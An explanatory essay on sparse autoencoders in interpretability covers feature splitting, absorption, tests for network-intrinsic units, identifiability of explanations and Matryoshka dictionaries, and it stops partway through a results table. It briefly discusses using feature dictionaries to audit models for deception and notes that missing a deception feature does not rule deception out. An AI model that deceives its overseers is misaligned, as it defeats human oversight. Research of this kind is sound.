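# Multiscale dictionaries versus parameter decomposition as responses to arbitrary feature granularity

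## Why do the features found in a network depend on the size of the dictionary?

Sparse dictionary learning is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into algorithms people can understand. It breaks a trained network's internal state into a list of directions, many of which match something recognisable, such as text in Arabic script or a DNA sequence. The researcher chooses the list's length before training the dictionary. A short list contains broad items, while a longer one contains narrower versions of them, plus some that the short list missed. This doesn't matter if the researcher only wants a convenient description, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to know what the network itself computes, because an item that appears only at certain list lengths may be a product of the method.

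### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the network computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation. Weight matrices, which are tables of numbers learned in training, turn the activation at one layer into the activation at the next, with some simple nonlinear steps in between. The weights stay the same for any text, so only the activations change from token to token.

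Neurons, the individual entries of the activation, are poor candidates for parts because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) had already offered an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Suppose that a network represents each feature, or property of the input, as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, and that there are more features than dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. The network can therefore store extra features along overlapping directions, which is called superposition. This causes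 interference, because reading out one feature also picks up a little of any others whose directions overlap with its own. The interference stays low if most features are absent from most inputs, because overlapping features then rarely occur together.

Elhage and colleagues found that a toy network with only two numbers in which to store five features stored more of them when each was active less often. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

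There is no settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three and worked with one, in which a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to. They admitted that this definition is slightly circular. So there is no independent list of a language model's features to check a method's results against.

If superposition is the obstacle, the remedy is to look for more directions than there are neurons, on the assumption that only a few are in use at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this with two matrices. The encoder E reads the activation x and produces a long vector f, and the decoder D tries to rebuild x from f:

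f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Here b and c are constant offsets, and σ is a function that sets negative values to zero. Each entry of f, together with its row of E and its column of D, is a latent. The row determines when the latent fires, and the column is the direction it adds to the rebuilt activation. Training adjusts E, D and the offsets to make the following loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(f)

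The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, where S grows with the activity in f and the researcher sets the weight λ. S is often the L1 norm, the sum of the latents' values. Other designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents on each token. This creates much the same pressure to use few latents per concept, because latents that one concept doesn't need can be used for another. Researchers usually measure sparsity by L0, the average number of latents active on a token.

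A vector of a few hundred numbers can be rebuilt from thousands of directions in infinitely many ways, so reconstruction accuracy alone can't determine which combination to use. The sparsity term favors combinations of fewer directions, in the hope that the sparsest one is also the one the network uses.

The loss does not determine the dictionary size, which is the number of latents, so researchers have to choose it. Budget and convenience influence that choice as much as any other factor. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, and did most of their detailed analysis on one with 4,096.

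### What happens as the dictionary grows

In a dictionary of 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found one that fired on base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 latents had three for base64. One fired mainly on letters, another fired mainly on digits, and the third, which at first looked arbitrary, fired on base64 strings that decode to ordinary text. A dictionary of 16,384 had many more base64 latents. Feature splitting is this replacement of one broad latent with several narrow ones as the dictionary grows.

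*Towards Monosemanticity* conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of "true features", many of them in tight clusters, and that a smaller dictionary covers the same ground with less specific features. If so, dictionary size only sets the resolution, and the "correct number" of latents matters less than one might fear. But the paper also found that latents did not divide like the branches of a tree as the dictionary grew, which fits this account poorly. Some latents at one size both split and merged to form those at the next.

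Splitting can be useful. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a dictionary with separate latents for tokens that start with a capital L and a lowercase l, and point out that either one latent or the pair may be more useful, depending on the purpose. Splitting is more worrying when the general latent disappears. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general, which may be the category the network acts on.

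The finer latents also may not reflect anything in the network. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data made of two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, for which the correct number of latents is two. Over a wide range of sparsity weights, a randomly built dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower total loss than the best possible dictionary of two. Splitting the clouds lowered the loss even though the data had no finer structure, so a researcher who saw only the loss would have wrongly preferred the larger dictionary.

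Absorption is harder to spot. A latent that seems to track a general property fails to fire in some cases where the property is present, because a more specific latent fires instead. According to *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, when A implies B, as being a pig implies being a mammal, the SAE tends to learn one latent for A and another for "B except A".

Chanin and colleagues studied a case in Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google. One latent appeared to detect tokens that start with S fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines false alarms and misses, and 1 is perfect). It did not fire on the token "short". Another latent, specific to that word, fired instead, and its direction contained a small "starts with S" component. This component was only about a fifth as large as the main latent's, but the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so the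 two contributions were similar. Switching off the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the letter S on that token. When the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from it, switching it off had no significant effect. The "short" latent therefore carried the first-letter information, although its label would not suggest this.

A simple example shows why this happens. Suppose a parent feature and a child feature have perpendicular directions of length 1, and the child occurs only with the parent. Both occur with probability p, and the parent occurs alone with probability q. An SAE with one latent for each feature has an expected penalty of 2p + q, because two latents fire whenever the child is present. If the child's latent also includes the parent's direction, and the parent's latent stays silent whenever the child occurs, the penalty drops to p + q and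 the reconstruction is exactly as good. Many SAEs hold decoder columns at length 1. The child's latent must then fire at √2, so the penalty drops only to about 1.41p + q.

Absorption can occur even when the dictionary has exactly as many latents as there are features. In a toy experiment, Chanin and colleagues gave an SAE four latents for four perpendicular features, so there was no superposition. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when the features occurred independently. When they made one feature the child of another, the child's latent absorbed the parent's direction, and the parent's latent stopped firing whenever the child occurred. However, across the public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, wider and sparser dictionaries showed more absorption. Shi and colleagues put the highest average rates at about 35% of the tokens that an ordinary trained classifier got right, and they caution that these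 rates depend on three hand-set thresholds and a single spelling task. The rates could be too high or too low, but Chanin and colleagues regard their count as an underestimate because it ignores cases where several latents share the absorbed property or the main latent fires weakly.

Using a smaller dictionary does not solve the problem. Shi and colleagues describe the opposite fault, called hedging, in which an SAE with fewer latents than there are features merges features that tend to occur together, because that lowers the reconstruction error.

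The third effect is composition, in which one latent represents a combination of unrelated features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of a network that represents an object's colour (red, green or blue) and its shape (circle, square or triangle). The activation for a blue square is the blue direction plus the square direction. An SAE with six latents can assign one to each colour and each shape, and then reconstruct all nine coloured shapes exactly with two latents active each time. Six latents are too few to give each coloured shape its own.

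With nine latents, the SAE can have one for each combination, such as "blue square" or "red circle", and rebuild the same nine activations just as exactly with only one latent active at a time.

| | Six latents | Nine latents |
|---|---|---|
| What each latent stands for | one colour or one shape | one colour-shape pair |
| Active latents per input | 2 | 1 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| L1 penalty, with perpendicular features and decoder columns of length 1 | 2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

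The reconstruction error is the same, but the combinations incur a smaller sparsity penalty, so training favours them. This happens even if colour and shape are uncorrelated. The network is the same in both columns, but adding three latents to the dictionary replaces the single "blue" latent with three that each fire on some blue things. With ten colours and ten shapes, the separate values need 20 latents and the combinations need 100, so the amount of combining depends on the size of the dictionary. The example also explains the latents that both split and merge, since "blue square" covers part of "blue" and part of "square".

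### Are any of these dictionaries complete and atomic?

Leask and colleagues devised two tests of the conjecture about true features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique (it has no variants), complete (it leaves out nothing necessary) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). If SAEs were converging on such a set, the latents of a small dictionary should reappear in some form in a large one, and at some size the dictionary should stop gaining new latents without starting to combine old ones.

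The first test, SAE stitching, moves latents from one dictionary to another. This is possible because an SAE's output is a sum of each latent's decoder direction times its value. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the layer 8 residual stream of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. The residual stream is the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. The smallest SAE had 768 latents, and each one after it had twice as many as the last, up to 98,304. They also used two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B from the public Gemma Scope collection, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

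If adding a latent from the larger SAE to the smaller one improves the reconstruction, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information and now counts it twice. Trying every combination would take too long, so a shortcut sorts the latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. A latent counts as novel if its decoder direction has a similarity below 0.7 to every decoder direction in the smaller SAE, and as a reconstruction latent otherwise. For the Gemma dictionaries, the cut-off that separated helpful from harmful additions was lower, at 0.4.

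Both kinds were common. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close match among the 768 in the smallest. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the small dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3. On text where this latent is active, the small SAE's squared error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, and the larger one's from 2.23 to 2.52. Adding all 657 latents to the small SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. The small dictionary therefore leaves out some features, as well as describing others more coarsely.

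Reconstruction latents cannot simply be added to the smaller SAE, so Leask and colleagues swapped them in for similar latents there, group by group. By adding the novel latents and then making these swaps, they could move step by step from 768 latents to 12,288. On average, both the additions and the swaps improved reconstruction, although a typical single swap made the error slightly worse. The additions raised the number of active latents (L0), while the swaps reliably lowered it. That is what one would expect if a large dictionary uses much of its extra capacity to represent the same information with fewer active latents. Some reconstruction latents also resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square".

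In a control comparison between SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a match above 0.7, which suggests that variation between training runs is not the main reason latents differ across sizes. The series also showed no sign of reaching an endpoint, as the squared error fell with every doubling, from 2.72 at the smallest size to 1.14 at the largest. L0 hardly changed after the first few doublings.

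The second test is whether the latents of a large dictionary can be decomposed further. A meta-SAE is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on activations. Leask and colleagues trained one with 2,304 meta-latents on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large GPT-2 dictionary. It reconstructed each direction from about four meta-latents and explained 55.47% of the variance. It decomposed a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, space and astronomy, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. The meta-latents for "Rugby" were sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, and words that start with R. Those for "Android", the operating system, were mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

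To check whether such breakdowns are meaningful, they gave GPT-4o-mini the explanations of the meta-latents active on a given latent and asked it to pick that latent's own explanation out of five. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected by chance. The test is lenient because the same model wrote the explanations, it described each meta-latent after seeing the latents that use it, and the four wrong answers came from random latents rather than near neighbours of the right one.

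Comparison with smaller dictionaries gives more persuasive evidence that the latents of a large dictionary seem to contain those of a smaller one. The meta-latents closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, 3,072, trained directly on the network's activations. When the researchers replaced each direction in the meta-SAE with the nearest one from such an SAE and retrained only the encoder, the meta-SAE performed almost as well as before.

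Leask and colleagues found no dictionary size that was both complete and atomic. The small dictionaries failed the test for completeness, and the large one they decomposed failed the test for atomicity. The evidence for the second failure is weaker. The meta-SAE explains 55% of the variance, so on average it leaves almost half of each direction unexplained. A lossy dictionary can also compress almost any large collection of related vectors, perhaps even a collection of genuine units. Shi and colleagues add that the meta-SAE reconstructs decoder weights without any test on activations or any intervention in the network, and that the stitching cut-off divides a continuous range of similarities. They consider the relation between these latents and the model's own units an open question.

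Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist. Their result concerns SAEs, and failing to find such units with one method is weak evidence that they don't exist. They also note that the study covers only two language models and none of the very large dictionaries, with tens of millions of latents, that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. Neither stitching nor the meta-SAE identifies canonical units or determines which dictionary size a researcher should use.

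They recommend that researchers who want canonical units look for them with another method, since training ever larger SAEs is unlikely to produce them. For a particular task, they recommend trying several dictionary sizes and keeping the one that works best. Their own benchmarks suggest that the best size has to be found by trial. Across eight datasets, the accuracy of a classifier limited to one latent rose with dictionary size on some and fell on others. In a test of removing one concept without disturbing others, larger dictionaries tended to do worse, though not with every increase in size.

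Some later methods, such as Matryoshka SAEs, still decompose activations but train several nested sizes within one dictionary, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a single size. Others, such as parameter decomposition, look for the network's parts in its weights instead of its activations.

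## What would make a unit belong to the network and not to the method?

Nested dictionaries and parameter decomposition could both return units that are readable but are products of the method. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the goal as carving a network "at its joints" and report broad agreement that how to do this remains a central problem. A unit is network-intrinsic if the network's computation determines it and the analyst's settings do not. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they need more specific properties they can test experimentally.

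### Four tests

The four tests below combine requirements from several papers, none of which sets out the whole list.

If units belong to the network, a researcher should find the same units when repeating the decomposition with a different dictionary size, random seed (which sets the starting values for training) or penalty weight, because these changes don't affect the network. This requirement extends the uniqueness requirement in the definition of canonical units by Leask and colleagues, who mainly varied dictionary size.

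The network should also make causal use of the unit. Sharkey and colleagues point out that the texts on which a direction is most active often suggest a plausible meaning even for an arbitrarily chosen direction. A readable label is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it. They want an explanation to predict the downstream effects of removing or activating the part it describes. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) are stricter in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, and want to be able to remove any combination of the parts that an input doesn't need without changing the output.

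The test of form comes from the same paper. A unit passes if we can write it in terms of the network's own weights and nonlinear steps. Some methods instead fit simple functions to the change in activations from one layer to the next. Bushnaq and colleagues object that these functions have a different mathematical form from the network's, which makes it hard to relate them to the weights and nonlinear steps that do the computing. In practice, a researcher who wants to change a behaviour can't tell which weights to edit. Sharkey and colleagues make a similar complaint about sparse dictionaries, whose latents describe a mechanism's inputs and outputs but not the mechanism itself.

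Finally, the units should explain inputs outside the sample that produced them. Bushnaq and colleagues want this because a description fitted to one kind of text may not predict what the network does on another. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network to include predicting its behaviour on arbitrary inputs. They cite Kissane and colleagues, who found that SAEs trained on general text mostly lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text had them. Labels can also depend on the sample. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed people the texts that most activated certain directions in BERT, an early Google language model, and found that the meanings people gave to a direction varied greatly with the collection the texts came from.

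### Why a unit can pass one test and fail another

Stability is the easiest criterion to misread, because a method can give stable results without finding the network's features. Principal component analysis (PCA), an older method that finds the directions along which activations vary most, has no dictionary size or sparsity penalty to set, and its results barely depend on chance. This stability comes from the data and the mathematics of the method. But PCA can't return more directions than the activation has dimensions, so it can't recover the features of a network that uses superposition.

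The same can happen with an SAE. Because the sparsity penalty rewards absorption, SAEs trained from different seeds will tend to absorb the same features. Agreement between seeds shows that the data and the loss together determine which features the SAE finds, which is a weaker result than showing that the network determines them. Changing the penalty or the training text is a harder test because it varies the other possible causes of agreement.

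A causal effect has a different weakness, since it gives little evidence about whether the unit is the right size. In the colour-and-shape example, removing the "blue square" direction would change what the network does with blue squares, so the experiment would seem to succeed even though the network has no separate unit for them.

The problem is worse at the extremes. Bushnaq and colleagues note that, without some requirement of simplicity, one could call the whole model a single component and declare the decomposition finished. That component would pass all four tests, because it is the same every time, removing it changes the output, it has the network's own form, and it predicts the network's behaviour on every input. A list of every individual weight would do about as well. So the tests are useful only for comparing decompositions that already explain something, meaning that each part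 is simple and only a few parts are at work on any input. Somebody has to decide what counts as simple, and that decision can reintroduce the choice of granularity.

Bushnaq and colleagues describe a toy network where this happens. It holds 64 small circuits in layers only 21 neurons wide, and only one circuit is active at a time. Each circuit is a rank-one matrix, which reads one direction and writes one direction. The circuits come in groups of eight that share the same source or target neurons, and the eight matrices in a group add up to another rank-one matrix. The network therefore has two descriptions, one with eight parts and one with 64. Both use one part at a time, so minimizing the number of active parts doesn't distinguish them. Bushnaq and colleagues prefer the 64, since each does only one job, and they add a penalty on parts that the network needs often. They say they aren't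 confident this is the best way to measure simplicity.

Being a piece of the network's weights isn't enough to make a unit belong to the network either. There are infinitely many ways to write a large weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, and all of them consist of such pieces.

### How many explanations fit one small network?

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether a strict enough causal test would leave only one explanation, using networks small enough to search very thoroughly. They borrow the term identifiability from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data allow only one set of values for its parameters. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the field's own standards.

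Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, trained to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways. For example, the network could compute "a or b" and rule out "a and b", or it could check for "a without b" or "b without a". A mechanistic explanation should identify which method the network uses and which neurons carry out each step.

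Méloux and colleagues first searched from the network towards the algorithm. They ran every possible subnetwork with all other neurons and connections removed, and kept the 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates so that the gates' values always agreed with the activations. They found 45,543 such readings, an average of about 536 per subnetwork.

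Méloux and colleagues then searched in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. A placement of those values counted as perfect only if changing a value in the algorithm and making the matching change in the neurons always led to the same output. Both algorithms had perfect placements, 159 in total. That brings the total for this one network to 45,702 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another. They call two explanations incompatible if both address the same behaviour and simplify it in the same way, but disagree about the algorithm or where in the network it runs.

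| What they varied or examined | Result |
|---|---|
| Hidden layers widened from 2 to 5 neurons, searching from the network | Median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 |
| Hidden layers widened from 2 to 5 neurons, searching from the algorithm | Median rose from 8 to 3,700 |
| Networks with exactly one explanation | None when searching from the network; under 2% when searching from the algorithm |
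| Last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s | 3,209 working subnetworks |

These counts may be inflated, because two subnetworks count as different even if they differ by a single connection, and a network with spare capacity will contain many near-copies. Training one network on several logic gates at once did reduce the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. But the search from the network also missed some explanations, because it ignored gates spread across several neurons. Near-copies can't explain the most awkward result, that two different algorithms both fit the same network perfectly.

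Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation. They suggest stricter criteria that also require a justification for what an explanation leaves out, though they didn't show that this would leave only one. One such criterion is that researchers can remove the unneeded parts in any combination, which could rule out some of the 85 subnetworks. The experiments concern neurons and logic gates, so the counts don't carry over to SAE latents or pieces of weight matrices. But they do show that many different explanations can each combine perfect prediction with a perfect causal match. Méloux and colleagues accept that language models might be different, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why.

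### Does a correct set of units exist?

There are three broad positions: a network has one correct set of units, it has real units at several granularities, or units are tools that researchers choose for a task. A result that counts as a failure under one position may be acceptable under another.

| Test | One correct set | Several real granularities | Tools for a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | The same units at every setting | Broad units survive when finer ones appear | Not needed |
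| Causal use | Needed | Needed separately for broad and fine units | Needed if the task is to control the network |
| Network's own form | Needed | Needed at each granularity | Helpful for editing weights |
| Other inputs | Needed | Needed | Needed for the inputs in the task |

The case for one correct set of units starts from the fact that a trained network is a fixed object that carries out a definite calculation. It also appears to use only some of its weights on each input, which suggests that it has separate parts to find. Parameter decomposition can recover the mechanisms of toy networks where researchers already know them, which shows that the question has a right answer at least some of the time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend a general version of this view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that networks contain implicit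 explanations that people can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a model is therefore well defined. However, several explanations could fit a model equally well, so this realism about explanations is compatible with the XOR result and does not by itself establish that only one set of units is correct.

Bushnaq and colleagues call components that meet all their requirements strong candidates for a network's "ground truth" mechanisms, but they add in a footnote that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist in non-toy networks. Success on toy networks can't establish that they exist there, because the researchers already knew the toy networks had something to recover.

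The strong feature hypothesis, as Lewis Smith (2024) calls it in *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*, is the most ambitious claim about a single correct set of features. In Smith's account, it assumes that everything the network represents is a direction in its activation space, and that each such direction stands for one thing a person can understand in isolation (monosemanticity). If both assumptions hold, a large enough catalogue of features would describe the model completely. Some AI safety proposals rely on this, since they involve listing all of a model's features and checking whether each is safe. Smith thinks there is good evidence that networks represent many things as directions, but that this is a long way from showing that they represent everything this way.

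One of his objections is that the world has no obvious stock of simple concepts for the directions to match. It is unclear whether "dog" is simple or a compound of breeds, and whether a network should have a separate feature for "greyhound" or treat it as a variation on "dog". Adding latents doesn't settle this, because a large enough dictionary could assign one to every data point. He also objects that some parts of a computation may have no meaning outside it. A program that repeats a step needs a counter, and the counter makes sense only to someone who knows what the program is doing. If a network has anything similar, a list of the texts that activate it won't explain it.

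Smith's deepest objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit from tacit representation. A chess player might picture the board, but choosing a move on the pictured board is much the same problem as choosing one on the real board. At some point there must be machinery that does the right thing without consulting a further representation. A network could similarly move knights correctly through various circuits and rules of thumb, with no feature for how knights move. Smith's clearest case is AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. If it selects a move because of a search 200 moves deep, the reasons for that choice may not be recorded in any one place. This shows that tacit knowledge is possible, but it is weaker evidence about language models, where Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search.

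In a later review of the post, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and titled it "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong". He had said in the discussion below the post that a wide enough or well-tuned SAE ought to converge on the true features if they existed, and that he knew of no evidence of such convergence, even in toy models. The toy SAE that Chanin and colleagues trained on independent features is only a partial counterexample, because they had matched its size to the number of features.

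These are strong arguments against a complete catalogue of features, but much weaker ones against a correct set of mechanisms in the weights. Smith suggests that circuits may come first, with features as a residue they sometimes leave. Someone could accept nearly everything in his post and still think the weights divide into parts in one correct way.

Fewer people in this literature explicitly defend the view that several granularities are real, but there is a good argument for it. Suppose one later step in a network responds to punctuation in general, while another responds only to question marks. Both categories then have their own effects, and a decomposition that kept only one would misdescribe the network. On this view, feature splitting is harmless as long as the broad unit remains, but absorption is an error because it damages the broad unit. Méloux and colleagues note that philosophers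 of science often accept several explanations of one thing when those explanations address different questions or work at different levels of abstraction.

This position could easily lead us to count too many units as real, since an SAE can always divide a round cloud of points into smaller pieces. The causal test therefore has to apply to each granularity separately. If all punctuation marks have the same effect on the network's later computation, the network has no finer unit for question marks. Appealing to levels also doesn't help with the XOR network, because Méloux and colleagues held the question and the kind of simplification fixed, so their explanations conflict at the same level.

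People who treat units as tools can accept that conflict. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different entities but make the same predictions, and Méloux and colleagues raise the possibility that interpretability may be in a similar position. Leask and colleagues' advice to choose a dictionary size by trial fits this view, as does Sharkey and colleagues' remark that even confused concepts can be useful in practice. A tool can still fail to predict and control the network's behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues add that it should be compared with other ways of doing the same job, including ones that don't involve interpretability.

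The tool view gives up any claim to completeness. Smith distinguishes finding an example of worrying behaviour from guaranteeing that there is none. Finding a feature for deception is useful even if the dictionary describes the rest of the network poorly. But failing to find one shows that the network isn't deceptive only if the dictionary leaves nothing out and the network can't deceive without an explicit feature for it.

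## How do Matryoshka and hierarchical dictionaries keep several granularities at once?

An ordinary SAE has a single dictionary size, which is a problem even for a researcher who doubts that any size is the correct one. A circuit, the chain of steps behind some behaviour, may use both a broad category and a narrow one at the same layer. Noa Nabeshima points out in *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that a single dictionary size may not be enough to trace such a circuit, and it isn't clear how to combine several. One very large dictionary would lose broad latents to absorption, and trying several sizes, as Leask and colleagues advise, takes a lot of compute.

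Matryoshka SAEs change the loss so that one large dictionary keeps both broad and narrow latents. Other designs change the structure of the dictionary or the way the encoder picks latents.

### Several sizes in one dictionary

Matryoshka dictionaries are named after Russian nesting dolls. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) adapted a method for training vectors whose first few entries are a usable summary on their own. The SAE has the usual encoder and decoder, but its latents come in a fixed order. The researcher picks a series of sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < mₙ, where mₙ is the size of the whole dictionary.

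The encoder computes the value of every latent once. The decoder then rebuilds the activation x n times, and the i-th reconstruction can use only the first mᵢ latents:

x̂ᵢ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘᵢdₘᵢ + offset

Here fⱼ is the value of latent j and dⱼ is its decoder direction. The loss adds up the errors of all n reconstructions:

loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

Bussmann and colleagues also add a small standard term that discourages latents from going permanently silent.

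The Matryoshka dictionary for Gemma 2 2B has five nested sizes: 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 latents contribute to all five reconstructions, and the last 34,816 contribute to only one. The early latents therefore have to reconstruct as much of each activation as they can without the later ones, which favours properties that are common across text. The later latents only need to add what the earlier ones miss.

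BatchTopK enforces sparsity. For a batch of B tokens and a target of K latents per token, it keeps the B × K largest values in the whole batch and sets the rest to zero, so a given token can use more or fewer than K latents. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this rule, so whether an early latent fires no longer depends on the later ones. A researcher can then cut the dictionary down to any of the nested sizes.

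The limit on active latents applies to the whole dictionary, not to each size separately, and the early latents use most of it. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*, an earlier post by Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, reports that about 22 of the 32 latents active on an average token were among the first 2,304 of 36,864.

The prefix sizes can also be random. Nabeshima, who developed the method independently, used ten sizes for each batch. One was always the full dictionary, and the others were drawn from a distribution that favours short prefixes. In theory this gives a smoother gradation from general to specific than five fixed blocks. Bussmann and colleagues found little difference in practice, but they used fixed sizes for their main experiments because random ones did slightly worse on two benchmarks.

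### Why nesting discourages absorption

The earlier example of a parent feature and a child that never occurs without it shows how the extra reconstructions change what the SAE learns. Let their directions be perpendicular unit vectors p and c, so that the input is p + c when the child is present. Suppose the loss adds a penalty of λ for each active latent, whatever its value.

For an input p + c, an SAE without absorption uses one latent for the parent p and another for the child c, with a sparsity penalty of 2λ. An absorbing SAE uses a single latent along p + c and leaves the parent's latent inactive, with a penalty of λ. Both reconstruct the input perfectly, so in an ordinary SAE the absorbing solution has a lower loss for any positive λ.

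We now add a second reconstruction that can use only the parent's latent. The honest SAE rebuilds p and misses c, for a squared error of 1. The absorbing SAE rebuilds nothing, so its squared error is 2, the squared length of p + c.

| | Honest | Absorbing |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of active latents | 2λ | λ |
| Error with both latents available | 0 | 0 |
| Error with only the parent's latent available | 1 | 2 |
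| Total for an ordinary SAE | 2λ | λ |
| Total with the extra reconstruction | 1 + 2λ | 2 + λ |

The honest solution now has a lower loss whenever λ is below 1. This is a mild condition, because an ordinary SAE would do better to ignore a feature of length 1 if λ were above 1. Activating a latent for that feature reduces the squared error by 1 but adds a penalty of λ. BatchTopK has no λ, but it limits the total number of activations in a batch, so activating one latent leaves fewer activations for others.

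The condition extends to more than two reconstructions. Let w be the total loss weight on the reconstructions that include the parent's latent but not the child's. The honest solution then has loss w + 2λ and the absorbing one has loss 2w + λ, so the honest solution has the lower loss when λ is below w. Adding more nested sizes between parent and child, or putting more weight on the small sizes, should therefore reduce absorption.

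But w is zero if no boundary falls between the two latents. They then appear in the same reconstructions, and the loss favours absorption as much as it does in an ordinary SAE. More than half the latents in the Gemma dictionary are in its last block, where the loss does nothing to stop an even narrower latent from absorbing a narrow one. Nabeshima suspects a similar problem with random sizes, because a random boundary will rarely fall between two neighbouring latents.

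If the child's latent comes before the parent's, the extra reconstruction makes the problem worse by rewarding a latent along p + c, which rebuilds the input perfectly on its own. A commenter on Nabeshima's post describes how this order could arise. Suppose the parent is present in 30% of inputs with length 2, and the child in 15% with length 10. Leaving out the parent adds 1.2 to the average squared error, while leaving out the child adds 15, so the SAE would probably learn the child first. The commenter adds that language models may never contain features like this.

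The example also fixes the parent latent's direction at p. Training can change that direction, and when the parent latent must reconstruct p + c by itself, it can lower its error by shifting slightly towards c, which is a form of hedging.

### Tests on toy data, children's stories and Gemma

Bussmann and colleagues first tried artificial data with 20 features arranged in a tree, so that each feature could occur only when its parent did. They trained an ordinary SAE and a Matryoshka SAE, each with 20 latents. In the ordinary SAE, the parents' latents stopped firing when a child feature was present. In the Matryoshka SAE, they kept firing, and the decoder directions matched the true ones apart from small overlaps.

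This comparison may overstate the Matryoshka SAE's advantage because, according to Bussmann and colleagues, only that SAE has a control that steers sparsity towards the true average of about 1.23 active features. Absorption keeps some latents inactive, so an SAE that has to reach the true number gains less from it. Nabeshima reports that the method recovered the true features of a similar toy model on most runs, but sometimes a latent, usually just one, got stuck in a bad state.

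The next test used a four-layer language model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In an ordinary SAE with 300 latents, one latent fires on "she", "her", "girl" and female names such as Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the closest equivalent often doesn't fire on Lily and Sue, because each name now has its own latent. The larger dictionary distinguishes the names, but its broad latent no longer shows that the model treats them as female.

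Nabeshima's ordinary SAE no longer had the broad latent at 25,000 latents, and its closest match fired only on forms of "she". A Matryoshka SAE of the same size and sparsity had a latent whose activity correlated at 0.98 with the original broad latent, as well as separate latents for Lily and Sue.

This is a hand-picked case, but Nabeshima also ran a systematic comparison, matching every latent in a set of small ordinary SAEs to the latent in each large SAE that correlated best with it. For the smaller reference SAEs, the average match was better in the Matryoshka SAE at every place tested in the network except before the first block and at the output of the first attention layer. The comparison shows that nesting preserves what a small SAE finds, but it can't show that the network uses those categories, because the reference latents come from SAEs too. Nabeshima also saw some cases that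 looked like absorption in the Matryoshka SAEs, though fewer than in the ordinary ones.

Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs with 65,536 latents on the layer 12 residual stream of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with six other SAE designs. One was a plain BatchTopK SAE, which differs only in having a single dictionary size. The contrast is clearest on Chanin and colleagues' first-letter task.

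| With 40 active latents per token on average | Matryoshka | Plain BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
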